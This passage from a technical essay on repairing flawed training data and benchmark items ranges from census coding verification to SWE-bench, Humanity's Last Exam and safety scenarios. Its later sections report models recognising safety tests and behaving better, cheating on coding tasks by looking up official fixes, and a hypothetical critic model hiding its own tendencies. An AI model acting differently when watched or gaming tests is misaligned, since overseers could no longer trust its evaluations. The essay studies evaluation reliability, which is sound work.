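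Telling the rewriter only that a draft failed would limit this risk, but it would also make genuine repairs harder. A compromise is to describe the fault in terms of the written policy and withhold the judge's score and exact comments.

### What a second check found in recovered examples

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study of recovery includes a useful test of whether a check still means anything after data are repaired to pass it, although they didn't design it as one. Their examples had to pass two checks. A *source check* compared each answer with the passage it came from, and a *quality check* scored the question and answer without using the passage.

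When a draft failed the source check, the program tried to recover it. It treated a score below 0.5 as a sign of a faulty prompt and first tried stricter instructions to stay within the passage. It treated a failing score of 0.5 or more as bad luck and first tried different temperatures. It could also write a new question. It stopped at the first version that passed the source check, and only then ran the quality check on it.

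The quality check had no influence on which version of each of these drafts the program kept, so it was a withheld check for them. About half of them failed it, compared with about a quarter of the drafts that had passed the source check at the first attempt.

That looks bad for recovery, but the recovered examples may simply have been harder to begin with. The study also ran both checks on the original drafts, which makes it possible to calculate roughly how often the failed drafts would have failed the quality check before any recovery. The shares failing the quality check, with a 14-billion-parameter judge, were:

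| Generator's parameters | Passed source check at once | Failed source check, before recovery | Recovered to pass source check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 28% | 49% | 51% |
| 4 billion | 23% | 54% | 45% |
| 8 billion | 23% | 48% | 51% |

The recovered drafts did about as badly as the drafts they replaced, so most of the gap probably comes from the cases being harder. There is little sign here that recovery damaged the answers.

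However, passing the source check was a fairly good sign that a first draft would also pass the quality check, but it was no such sign for recovered drafts. First drafts that passed the source check were much less likely to fail the quality check than those that didn't. A developer who took a pass on the source check as equally good evidence of quality for both groups would have been wrong about twice as often with recovered drafts as with first drafts.

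The comparison has limits. Recovery was meant to make answers more faithful to the passage, so there was no particular reason to expect it to raise their quality scores. The program also recovered only 76% of the failures from the smallest generator and just over 90% from the other two, so the last two columns don't cover exactly the same cases.

The program then allowed each draft that failed the quality check one rewrite based on the judge's criticism. Of the failed drafts, 21% from the smallest generator and 67% from the largest passed after the rewrite. Rewritten drafts made up more than a fifth of the accepted data from the largest generator.

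Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe sending the rewrites back to the quality check but not to the source check, because the rewriter was supposed to leave the facts unchanged. Running the source check on them would have tested whether it did, but only weakly. On a separate benchmark of answers from conversations, the judge used for the source check accepted 80% of the faithful answers, but only 36% of the answers it accepted were faithful.

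Recovered examples came disproportionately from cases where the generator did poorly, which may be why they didn't clearly help the trained models. The researchers instead suggest that around 3,000 training examples per condition may have been too few to reveal differences in quality.

### Counting planted faults after replacing them

Planting known faults is a good way to test a check, but the results are hard to interpret when a program replaces the faulty examples. Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted faults in about 20% of their examples, such as answers that contradicted the passage or belonged to a different subject. They report an "injection recall" of 89.3% for targeted recovery with the largest generator, compared with 48.7% for blind regeneration, and conclude that targeted recovery is much better at catching faults.

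The two figures can't measure the same thing. Targeted recovery rejected only 925 of 8,039 examples in the end. If about 1,600 of the 8,039 had planted faults, 89.3% of those would be more than 1,400.

The numbers add up if the 89.3% refers to examples that failed a check before recovery, including those that the program later replaced and accepted. Combining that rate with the study's rejection rate for examples without planted faults gives about 3,320 rejections, close to the 3,390 examples that failed before recovery. The same calculation for blind regeneration gives about 2,200, close to the 2,235 examples that it permanently rejected. The study seems to have compared initial failures under one method with final rejections under the other, so the comparison is not evidence that targeted recovery catches more faults.

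When a developer tests a repair program by planting faults in its data, the number of planted faults that fail the initial checks measures only the checks. The number finally rejected penalises the program for successful repairs, since it should accept an item once it has replaced the faulty answer with a sound one. But the new answer may have a fault of its own, so someone has to grade the replacements to evaluate the repairs.

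A new answer can completely fix an example whose planted answer contradicts the passage, but not one whose question is poor. Without recovery, the two checks together caught only 24% to 42% of planted faults in the questions, so many of those examples would have gone straight into the dataset.

### Checkers who can see the first answer

A different check is still a weak test if whoever applies it knows the expected answer. Statistical offices measured this effect in *coding*, which means sorting written answers into official categories. For example, a clerk reads that someone is a brain surgeon and enters the number for that occupation. A second clerk then verifies the work.

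In *dependent verification*, a second clerk sees the first clerk's code and decides whether to change it. In *independent verification*, the second clerk codes the same answer without seeing the first code, and someone compares the two. Harris's *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* summarizes studies of both methods at the US Census Bureau and the National Center for Health Statistics. Dependent verifiers accepted up to 70% of the wrong codes they saw. They almost never changed a right code to a wrong one, so nearly all their mistakes made the work look better than it was.

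Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, reports that the Swedish office assumed as a rule of thumb that dependent verifiers missed half of the errors. The office had tested this on its 1965 census. Three especially skilled coders worked separately on the same forms, and the office treated the code that most of them chose as correct. In one of the samples, the results for the easiest and hardest items were:

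| Item | Errors before verification | Errors after verification | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship to head of household | 19 of 1,147 | 9 | 53% |
| Industry | 80 of 548 | 53 | 34% |

The verifiers removed a smaller share of the errors from the harder item, which had more errors. Lyberg points out that the test was somewhat unfair to the verifiers, because when the three skilled coders disagreed, a code that one of them had chosen could still count as an error. But the verifiers still missed many errors, and verification added more than 20% to the cost of coding.

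Missing half of the errors has a much larger effect when an office uses a sample to decide whether to accept a whole batch. In Harris's example, an office checks 90 records and accepts the batch if it finds no more than seven errors. If 14% of the codes are wrong, the office accepts the batch 5% of the time when the verifier catches every error and 71% of the time when the verifier misses half of them.

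The US Census Bureau had three coders work independently in its 1960 census and took the majority's code. In 1970, it brought in a third coder only when the first two disagreed. In a study of cause-of-death codes that Harris describes, all three coders agreed in 90% of cases, and their code was right 98.5% of the time. When only two agreed, their code was right just under 80% of the time. So the amount of agreement helps show which examples need expert review.

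A model judge can be a dependent verifier too. If its prompt includes its earlier criticism alongside the revised draft, it may check only whether the rewriter addressed that criticism. If the prompt calls the reply "the safe version", it may check less carefully for harm. Hiding the first answer from clerks meant masking the form, copying it or using a separate sheet, all of which took time or money. With a model judge, the developer only has to leave the earlier verdicts, the rewriting instructions and the intended label out of the prompt.

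Not every check needs this care. Harris notes that dependent verification works better for items that need little judgment, such as sex or age. The same should be true of a check that looks for an empty field. Safety verdicts, where reasonable people can disagree, are the most open to influence.

Good evidence didn't always change how offices worked. Cevis and Peregoy's *An Overview of Quality Control Procedures in the Economic Area* describes Census Bureau operations in the 1980s in which inspectors still looked at the recorded industry code and decided whether it was right. The Bureau's methods staff usually recommended that inspectors be separate from the production unit, or at least be its most experienced workers, but managers often ignored this. Data-entry staff took turns as inspectors, partly so everyone had a chance to earn production bonuses.

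For work on computer terminals, the Bureau used a better method. Staff processed a sample of firms a second time with the same software, which stored the new results in a separate file, and the computer matched the two files. Computers made independent verification easier, as they also do for generated data.

### Checks that make the same mistakes

Two checkers can work separately and still make the same mistake. Lyberg repeats Harris's example from coding causes of death. The instructions give the code 111 for a certain diagnosis, but a later instruction changes it to 123 if the form also mentions a second diagnosis. Two careless coders who stop reading at the first instruction will outvote a careful one, and the office will record an error against the careful coder. Staff at the US health department looked for evidence that poor coders made good ones look worse in this way and didn't find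 it. Lyberg thinks it must still happen occasionally, particularly when an office issues new instructions in the middle of a census.

In another study that Lyberg cites, an expert reviewed codes on which independent coders had agreed and judged 0.7% to 1.8% of them wrong. That rate is low compared with dependent verification, but language models may share more of their mistakes than human coders do, because many have trained on similar web text and some on each other's output.

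In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the more accurate models also tended to share errors across developers.

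*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The paper did not study repaired safety data. Its findings suggest that a judge from a different developer is a better choice than a second copy of the generator, but that developers still shouldn't treat that judge's errors as independent of the generator's.

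A second check can help much less if it tends to accept the same bad examples as the first. In the retrying example with no limit on attempts, 15.4% of the accepted examples were bad. Suppose the developer runs a second check on them with the same general error rates, rejecting 5% of good drafts and accepting 10% of bad ones. If its errors are unrelated to the first check's, discarding the examples it rejects cuts the bad share to 1.9%. But if it accepts half of the bad examples that the first check accepted, the bad share falls only to 8.7%.

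The check with shared errors is the weaker safeguard, but it also looks more reassuring because it accepts 88% of the data, while the check with unrelated errors accepts 82%. A developer who sees two checks agree more often therefore can't assume that the data are better.

### Keeping one check back

The most direct remedy is to keep one independent check out of the whole process and run it once, on the finished dataset, to estimate how many bad examples remain.

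Its failure rate needs a correction because it also makes mistakes. If r is the share of good examples that it rejects and b is the share of bad examples that it accepts, then

bad share = (failure rate − r) / (1 − r − b)

If r is 5% and b is 10%, a failure rate of 18.1% means that 15.4% of the examples are bad ((0.181 − 0.05) / 0.85). In the retrying example, this is correct if the two checks' errors are unrelated. If the withheld check shares half of the first check's mistakes, 11.9% of the examples fail it, and the formula gives 8%, about half the true share.

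The error comes from using a value of b that applies to fresh drafts. The bad examples left after repair differ from fresh drafts because every one of them has already passed a check it should have failed. The developer therefore has to measure b on repaired examples, which requires people to label some of them.

A withheld check also becomes less informative with reuse. If the developer sees which items fail, rewrites them and runs the check again, the check has become part of the rule for when to stop. Discarding the failures once is less harmful, but the check can no longer measure the quality of the remaining data, since all of it passed. A developer who plans several rounds of repair could use a different check for each round, or save a sample of human reviews for the end.

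If only one strong model is available, it may be more useful for generating data than for checking it. Lyberg gives the example of two groups of coders with error rates of 10% and 20%, each of which would catch half of the other's errors. Offices usually had the better group verify the worse group's work, which would leave 10% of the codes wrong. If the better group coded and the worse group verified, 5% would be wrong. The 5% figure depends on both groups being equally good at verifying, which Lyberg thought was roughly true of the Swedish coders but may not be true of models.

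Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results also support this. Without any filtering, replacing the smallest generator with the largest raised the trained model's overlap score by about 0.05, while for any one generator, the choice of filtering and recovery changed the score by at most 0.018.

### Auditing repaired examples blind

Human review is the usual last step, and it can have the same weaknesses as coding. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful pipeline that separates the writer from the judge. It was meant to produce pairs of replies, one good and one flawed, to test how well models can tell them apart before any training to follow instructions.

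Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reply to each question, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged it against every criterion for that question. The medical questions had almost 12 criteria on average. If the reply failed any of them, GPT-4.1 explained why and Gemini revised it, and this repeated until GPT-4.1 accepted the reply on every criterion. Gemini then wrote a flawed reply of similar length that had to break certain criteria and satisfy the rest, and GPT-4.1 checked it in the same way.

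Every pair had therefore passed all of GPT-4.1's checks. When people reviewed 100 of the 28,683 pairs, they agreed with the pipeline's labels on 92%. That is a good result, but because the sample was small, the share of all pairs that reviewers would consider wrong could plausibly be from 4% to 15%, or roughly 1,200 to 4,300 pairs.

The reviewers had to confirm that the good reply met all the criteria and that the flawed one broke exactly the intended ones. They must have known the intended answer, so this was dependent verification. If they missed half of the errors, as Statistics Sweden assumed its verifiers did, the true share would be closer to 16%. Nobody has measured whether these reviewers were swayed that much by knowing the answer, and having a list of specific criteria probably helped them. A blind check would have given them the two replies in random order and asked which criteria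 each one broke.

A blind audit of safety data could mix 200 repaired examples with 200 that passed at the first attempt and remove anything that reveals which is which. Reviewers would then label each example from scratch according to the written policy. If 15% of the repaired examples are bad and 8% of those that passed at first are, samples of this size are just about large enough to detect the difference. A larger sample of hard prompts would be better, since most of the false accepts are likely to be among them.

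Two reviewers could label each example separately, and a third could settle disagreements, as in the 1970 census. The developer should keep the separate labels as well as the final one, because frequent disagreement about a type of request may mean the policy is unclear. Lyberg reports that in a study of Sweden's labour force survey, only about 24% of the errors in industry codes were entirely the coder's fault. Most came from the list of codes or from the aids for applying it.

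The audit can also include some examples whose correct labels are known. Statistical offices called these a *master set* and used them to train coders, choose between them and notice when their work was getting worse. If reviewers miss 6 of 30 known bad examples, they are probably missing about a fifth of the other bad examples too, and the developer can raise the estimate of how many there are. The known examples should include both obvious failures and convincing repairs, because reviewers who catch every obvious failure may still miss a harmful reply that has been rewritten to sound responsible.

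## Failed test items in safety evaluations

A faulty test item counts directly towards the reported score, whereas a faulty training example is one of thousands that influence a model, and its effect may be too small to notice. Developers use these scores to decide whether a model is safe to release, so a faulty item can lead to a bad decision even if nothing is wrong with the model.

### What 50 flawed items do to a score

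Suppose a test has 400 easy items and 100 hard ones, and 50 of the 500 are flawed so that the grader marks every answer wrong. Model A can solve 90% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones. Model B can solve 85% and 70%. Without the flaws, A would score 80% and B 82%. The developer can keep the flawed items, drop them or repair them. If each repaired item is exactly as hard as it should have been, the scores are:

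| Flawed items | Model | Kept | Dropped | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly (40 easy, 10 hard) | A | 72.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| | B | 73.8% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| All among the hard items | A | 76.0% | 84.4% | 80.0% |
| | B | 75.0% | 83.3% | 82.0% |

When the flaws are spread evenly, dropping the flawed items gives the right scores and reduces precision very little, since the standard error for A rises from about 1.8 to 1.9 points. When the flaws are all in hard items, dropping those items causes deletion bias, which makes both models look better than they are and moves A ahead of B. Keeping the flawed items also puts A ahead.

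Repair gives the right scores in both cases, but only on the assumption that it doesn't change the items' difficulty. If the repairs turned the 50 hard items into easy ones, A would score 85% and B 83.5%, slightly further from the true scores than if the items were dropped.

### Removing flawed items from SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real software problems. Each item contains a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether the model's changes work. OpenAI found that some of these tests were too specific or had nothing to do with the problem, and that many descriptions were vague. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 items and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

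Discarding failed items is attractive because nobody has to write anything new. The remaining items are unchanged, and a list of their names fully documents the decision. Anyone with a model's old item-by-item results can calculate its score on the smaller set without rerunning the model.

But the review missed many flaws. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 items that an OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common flaw was a test that required a particular implementation. For example, one item's tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

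These 82 items make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a parameter from a later version of the software, and the hidden tests required that parameter. A flawed item like this is partly a test of memory if the model has seen the real fix in training.

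OpenAI chose the 138 items by looking at what o3 got wrong. This method efficiently finds tests that reject correct solutions, but it mostly misses tests that accept wrong ones, because o3 would usually have passed those. A developer who dropped only the flawed items found in such an audit would raise o3's score and leave its undeserved passes in place. Other models that fail the same items would also benefit, but a model that fails different items because of flawed tests would not.

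OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models had reached 80.3% on the benchmark, so if the estimate is right, at least 10 percentage points of that score came from broken tasks.

This time OpenAI looked for tests that checked too little as well as tests that were too strict. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and engineers, reviewing them separately, judged 249 broken. The largest disagreement was over tests that checked too little, which engineers chose as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. A developer who relies on models to find bad items may therefore leave in too many that are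 easy to pass.

### Repairing Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions on many subjects, and many of its answers are faulty. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 with reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. It also dropped 11 questions during labelling, some because the question itself made no sense.

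In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the whole of Humanity's Last Exam. They approved only 668 questions unchanged, so dropping the rest would have removed nearly three-quarters of the exam. They repaired another 1,143 and labelled the remaining 689 uncertain, noting the expertise needed to settle each one.

For each repair, two teams of experts separately proposed corrections, and a third group chose or combined them. Like Fellegi and Holt, the researchers wanted the smallest edit that would work, and they required that the question still test the same thing. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model proposes words and a larger model accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the larger model should accept a word if both models are the same. The official answer was less than 100%, because different hardware routines can give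 slightly different numbers. In theory, the answer is exactly 100%, so the experts changed only the answer.

The researchers tested eight models on the text-only questions and published a table of scores for seven of them. The second pair of columns covers only the questions whose wording or answer had changed:

| Model | All, original | All, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
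|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

All seven models gained 8 to 12 points, and their ranking stayed the same apart from a tie. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen, but Qwen had one of the smaller gains, so there is no sign that the repairs favoured it.

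The repaired questions seem easier than the unchanged ones, at least for weaker models. For five of the seven models, the gain on the whole exam was 26% of the gain on the repaired questions, which suggests that repaired questions make up about 26% of the exam. If so, Grok answered about 24% of the unchanged questions correctly, compared with 43% of the repaired ones. For Gemini, the two figures were nearly equal.

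An innocent explanation is that a wrong official answer makes an easy question look hard. But models also helped repair the questions. Reviewers compared the official answers with several models' attempts, and models could suggest corrections, although experts made the final decisions. If the experts sometimes settled on an answer because several models agreed on it, models would get credit on the revised exam for mistakes they share. Other experts could check for this by solving a sample of the repaired questions without seeing any model's answer.

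Repair also has a coverage problem. Zhai and colleagues attempted it only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can verify an answer objectively. If someone later drops the uncertain questions, the exam will lean further towards those subjects. In safety tests, the cases on which experts disagree may be the most important to include.

### Testing the tests with wrong answers

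Reading an item is a poor way to find out whether it accepts wrong answers. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked their items by writing wrong answers and grading them. The items were programming tasks for training, but each has hidden tests and can have the same flaws as a SWE-bench item.

One study started with 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual check, which requires the tests to fail on the faulty code and pass on the official fix. A model then wrote plausible but wrong solutions, as well as correct solutions that differed from the official one. In 30.0% of the tasks, a wrong solution passed all the tests. In 17.6%, the tests were too strict. One test was meant to check that a program inverts black-and-white images, but it ignored the result, so code that returned the image unchanged passed.

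The researchers kept 7,500 tasks. For 1,233 of them (16.4% of those kept, or 6.9% of all those the model judged), they had the model add a requirement to the description that the tests already enforced. They allowed this only if a user would notice the requirement. If the tests required the official fix's internal design, the researchers rejected the task, because adding that requirement would change the task from fixing a bug to copying a particular solution. The same distinction matters when repairing a safety test. If a judge penalises a refusal for not using certain words, the developer should correct the judge's rubric instead of telling the model being tested which words to use.

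To test whether the selection helped, Liu and colleagues trained one copy of a small Qwen model on the 7,500 accepted tasks and another on 7,500 tasks that were mostly rejects. The first copy did better on SWE-bench Verified at all five points where they compared the two.

The researchers also repaired the loose tests instead of discarding the tasks. A model added or tightened tests for 4,909 of the 5,351 loosely tested tasks, and the official fix still had to pass them. The researchers then trained two copies of the small model on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the old tests and one with the repaired tests. The copy trained with repaired tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 updates. The copy trained with the old tests had reached no more than 55.5% after 350 updates.

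During training, however, the copy with the old tests had looked better. By update 250, it had mastered 40.9% of its tasks, compared with 29.0% for the other copy. Some of those tasks probably counted as mastered only because the old tests gave full marks to wrong solutions. A benchmark with loose tests would overstate a model's ability in the same way.

Most of the comparisons in the study used only one training run per version. This comparison also shows that repaired tests are better than loose ones, but doesn't show that repairing a task is better than dropping it. A larger model trained on both the accepted and the repaired tasks scored 65.7%, against 63.8% for one trained on the accepted tasks alone, but two other settings also differed between the two.

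### Safety scenarios that models recognise as tests

Many safety tests have no official answer. Petri, for example, is a tool that Anthropic has used to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. An "auditor" model acts out a scenario from a short set of instructions, playing the user, inventing the results of any software tools and giving the tested model opportunities to misbehave. A judge model then scores the transcript.

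The most serious flaw in a safety test scenario is that the model may recognise it as a test and behave better than usual. This makes the model look safer than it is, whereas a flawed programming item usually makes a model look worse. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of 450 ordinary scenarios and would misbehave in 60% of 50 high-stakes ones, for a true rate of 7.8%. If it recognises the 50 as tests and behaves well in all of them, the measured rate is 1.8%. Dropping those 50 raises the rate only to 2.0%, because it removes the scenarios in which the model would misbehave most often. The case for repairing them instead is therefore strong.

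A cue that can reveal to the model that it is being tested may also be essential to the scenario. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) separates cues that come from the task, such as giving the model unusual authority or secret information, from cues that come from the environment, such as a tool that returns inconsistent results. Developers can usually remove environmental cues, but if they remove task cues, the scenario may no longer test what it was meant to.

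Anthropic repaired its scenarios in two ways. Staff rewrote the instructions by hand, for example by adding realistic names and removing statements that nobody was watching. A classifier also checked each of the auditor's actions and triggered a rewrite if the action seemed implausible. For Claude models, the changes together reduced how often the model said it was being tested by a median of 47.3%.

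After the repair, several models also became less likely to take drastic action without being asked. This wasn't always an improvement. Transcripts showed that some models had recognised the original test but missed the opportunity to act in the repaired version, where it came later in the conversation and among more routine material. A developer can catch this by recording whether the model ever noticed the opportunity and not counting the scenario as a pass if it didn't.

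*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used the tested model to improve its own test. Before each of the auditor's actions, a second copy of the tested model explained what made the proposed action look artificial. The auditor revised the action, and the copy chose the version that looked more like real use. In the main setup, this process ran twice for each of four candidate actions, and the copy then picked the best of the four.

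To measure the effect of the revisions, the researchers showed the tested model a whole audit beside a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit about half the time. All four models chose the audit more often after the revisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 10% to 26%, Gemini 3.5 Flash from 14% to 23%, Claude Opus 4.8 from 2% to 7% and GPT-5.5 from 1% to 6%.

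The revisions also changed what the tests measured. Scores for following instructions fell most for GPT-5.5's audits, from 0.88 to 0.73. The researchers traced this to GPT-5.5's role as critic, in which it considered the scenario's purpose only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. In a small follow-up test with Opus 4.8 as the critic, the audits followed their instructions again.

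GPT-5.5 also got a lower score for concerning behaviour after the revisions, while the other three models got higher scores. In the original audits, GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic action, such as emailing a regulator, typically when it had found documented wrongdoing, had been told bluntly to drop the matter, and had nobody else to contact. That situation never arose in the more realistic audits, so a reader who saw only the scores might wrongly conclude that GPT-5.5 had become safer. The revised audits also showed that Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests more often when they were part of routine work, a problem the cruder audits had missed.

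Using the tested model as critic also gives it some control over its own test. A model disposed to hide a tendency could recommend changes that keep the scenario from revealing it. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no reasoning of this kind, though they didn't investigate the possibility in detail. A critic from another developer would reduce the risk, but it might be worse at spotting the details that let the tested model recognize the scenario as a test.

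### Whether the revision removes the cue

If a model stops mentioning that it is being tested after a test item is revised, the revision may have removed the cue that revealed the test, or the model may still detect the cue without mentioning it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore measures both how often a model mentions a test unprompted and how well it distinguishes tests from real use when asked directly.

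The two measures can give very different impressions. In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, 11 rounds of revision reduced the score for Claude Opus 4.7's unprompted mentions of testing from 19% to under 1%. Yet when the same model compared the revised audits with real conversations, it still picked the real one 89% of the time, so plenty of cues remained.

This doesn't prove that Opus 4.7 knew it was being tested during the audits. A model that has to choose between two transcripts will look for differences it might otherwise overlook. The researchers regard unprompted mentions as a lower bound on awareness and the direct comparison as probably close to an upper bound. For Opus 4.7, the gap is so wide that the two bounds reveal little about what the model noticed during the test.

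The direct comparison is not an independent check either, because copies of the same model guided the revisions and then judged the results. However, the final comparison used real conversations and a different question, which makes it harder to pass by accident. A stronger check would add human judges, or a model that had no part in the revisions.

It is also unclear how much models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another that found at most small effects in openly available reasoning models. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The share of audits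 judged more realistic than real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the tested models cheated on their tasks about as often as before. Either awareness had little effect on cheating, or the remaining cues were enough to sustain its effect.

Planted cases could help here, as they do with other checks. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model with a marker that labels each instance of evaluation awareness. If a developer ran the original and revised scenarios through such a model and the marker appeared only on the originals, that would be better evidence that the revision worked than a model not mentioning that it was being tested. The result would still apply only to that model, and a more capable one might notice other cues.

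Developers can also start from real use instead of making an invented scenario more convincing. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One replays real work sessions and adds a test request at the end, and the other has the new model continue real conversations from which the developer has removed personal details. These methods leave fewer artificial cues to repair, but dangerous situations seldom occur in ordinary conversations, so developers will still need some invented scenarios.

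### Versions and double reporting

Any change to a test can make new scores incomparable with old ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4% on the original Humanity's Last Exam and 48.2% on the revised one. If a new model scored 48% on the revised exam, someone comparing that with Gemini's original score would mistake the effect of the revision for nearly eight points of progress.

The same benchmark name can also refer to different sets of items. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on 484 of the 500 items, while Liu and colleagues used 483 and list every item they left out, with the reason. Nine of the omitted items needed internet access, which they had blocked because models were looking up the official fix. In 60 trials on SWE-bench Pro with the usual settings, a model solved 39 tasks but had cheated on 19. With the internet blocked and the later code history deleted, it solved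 30 and they found no cheating.

A version number should cover the whole testing procedure as well as the items. Epoch AI says it substantially upgraded the software around its test in February 2026, so scores from before and after aren't directly comparable. Petri's auditor creates a new conversation from the same instructions every time, so the version number has to cover the auditor, the judge and any model that revises the scenario. Saved transcripts let others see what each model faced.

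How easily a developer can update old scores depends on how the test was fixed. If items were dropped, the developer can recalculate the scores from the item-by-item results. If only an official answer changed, the developer can regrade the saved responses. If the question or scenario changed, the developer has to run the old models again, which may be impossible if a company has withdrawn them. Even then, the developer can compare old and new models on the unchanged items.

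If a change log puts corrected answers online, they may end up in training data. OpenAI recommends measures such as password protection for published test material. A developer can publish the names of the changed items and the reasons for the changes, and keep the new text and answers in a protected file.

The developer should report scores on both the original and revised tests, with separate results for unchanged and repaired items. In the example with 50 flawed hard items, model A leads model B by 84.4% to 83.3% on the unchanged items, but B leads by 70% to 40% on the repaired ones. Readers can then see that B's overall lead depends entirely on the repaired items, and examine those 50 before deciding how much to trust it.
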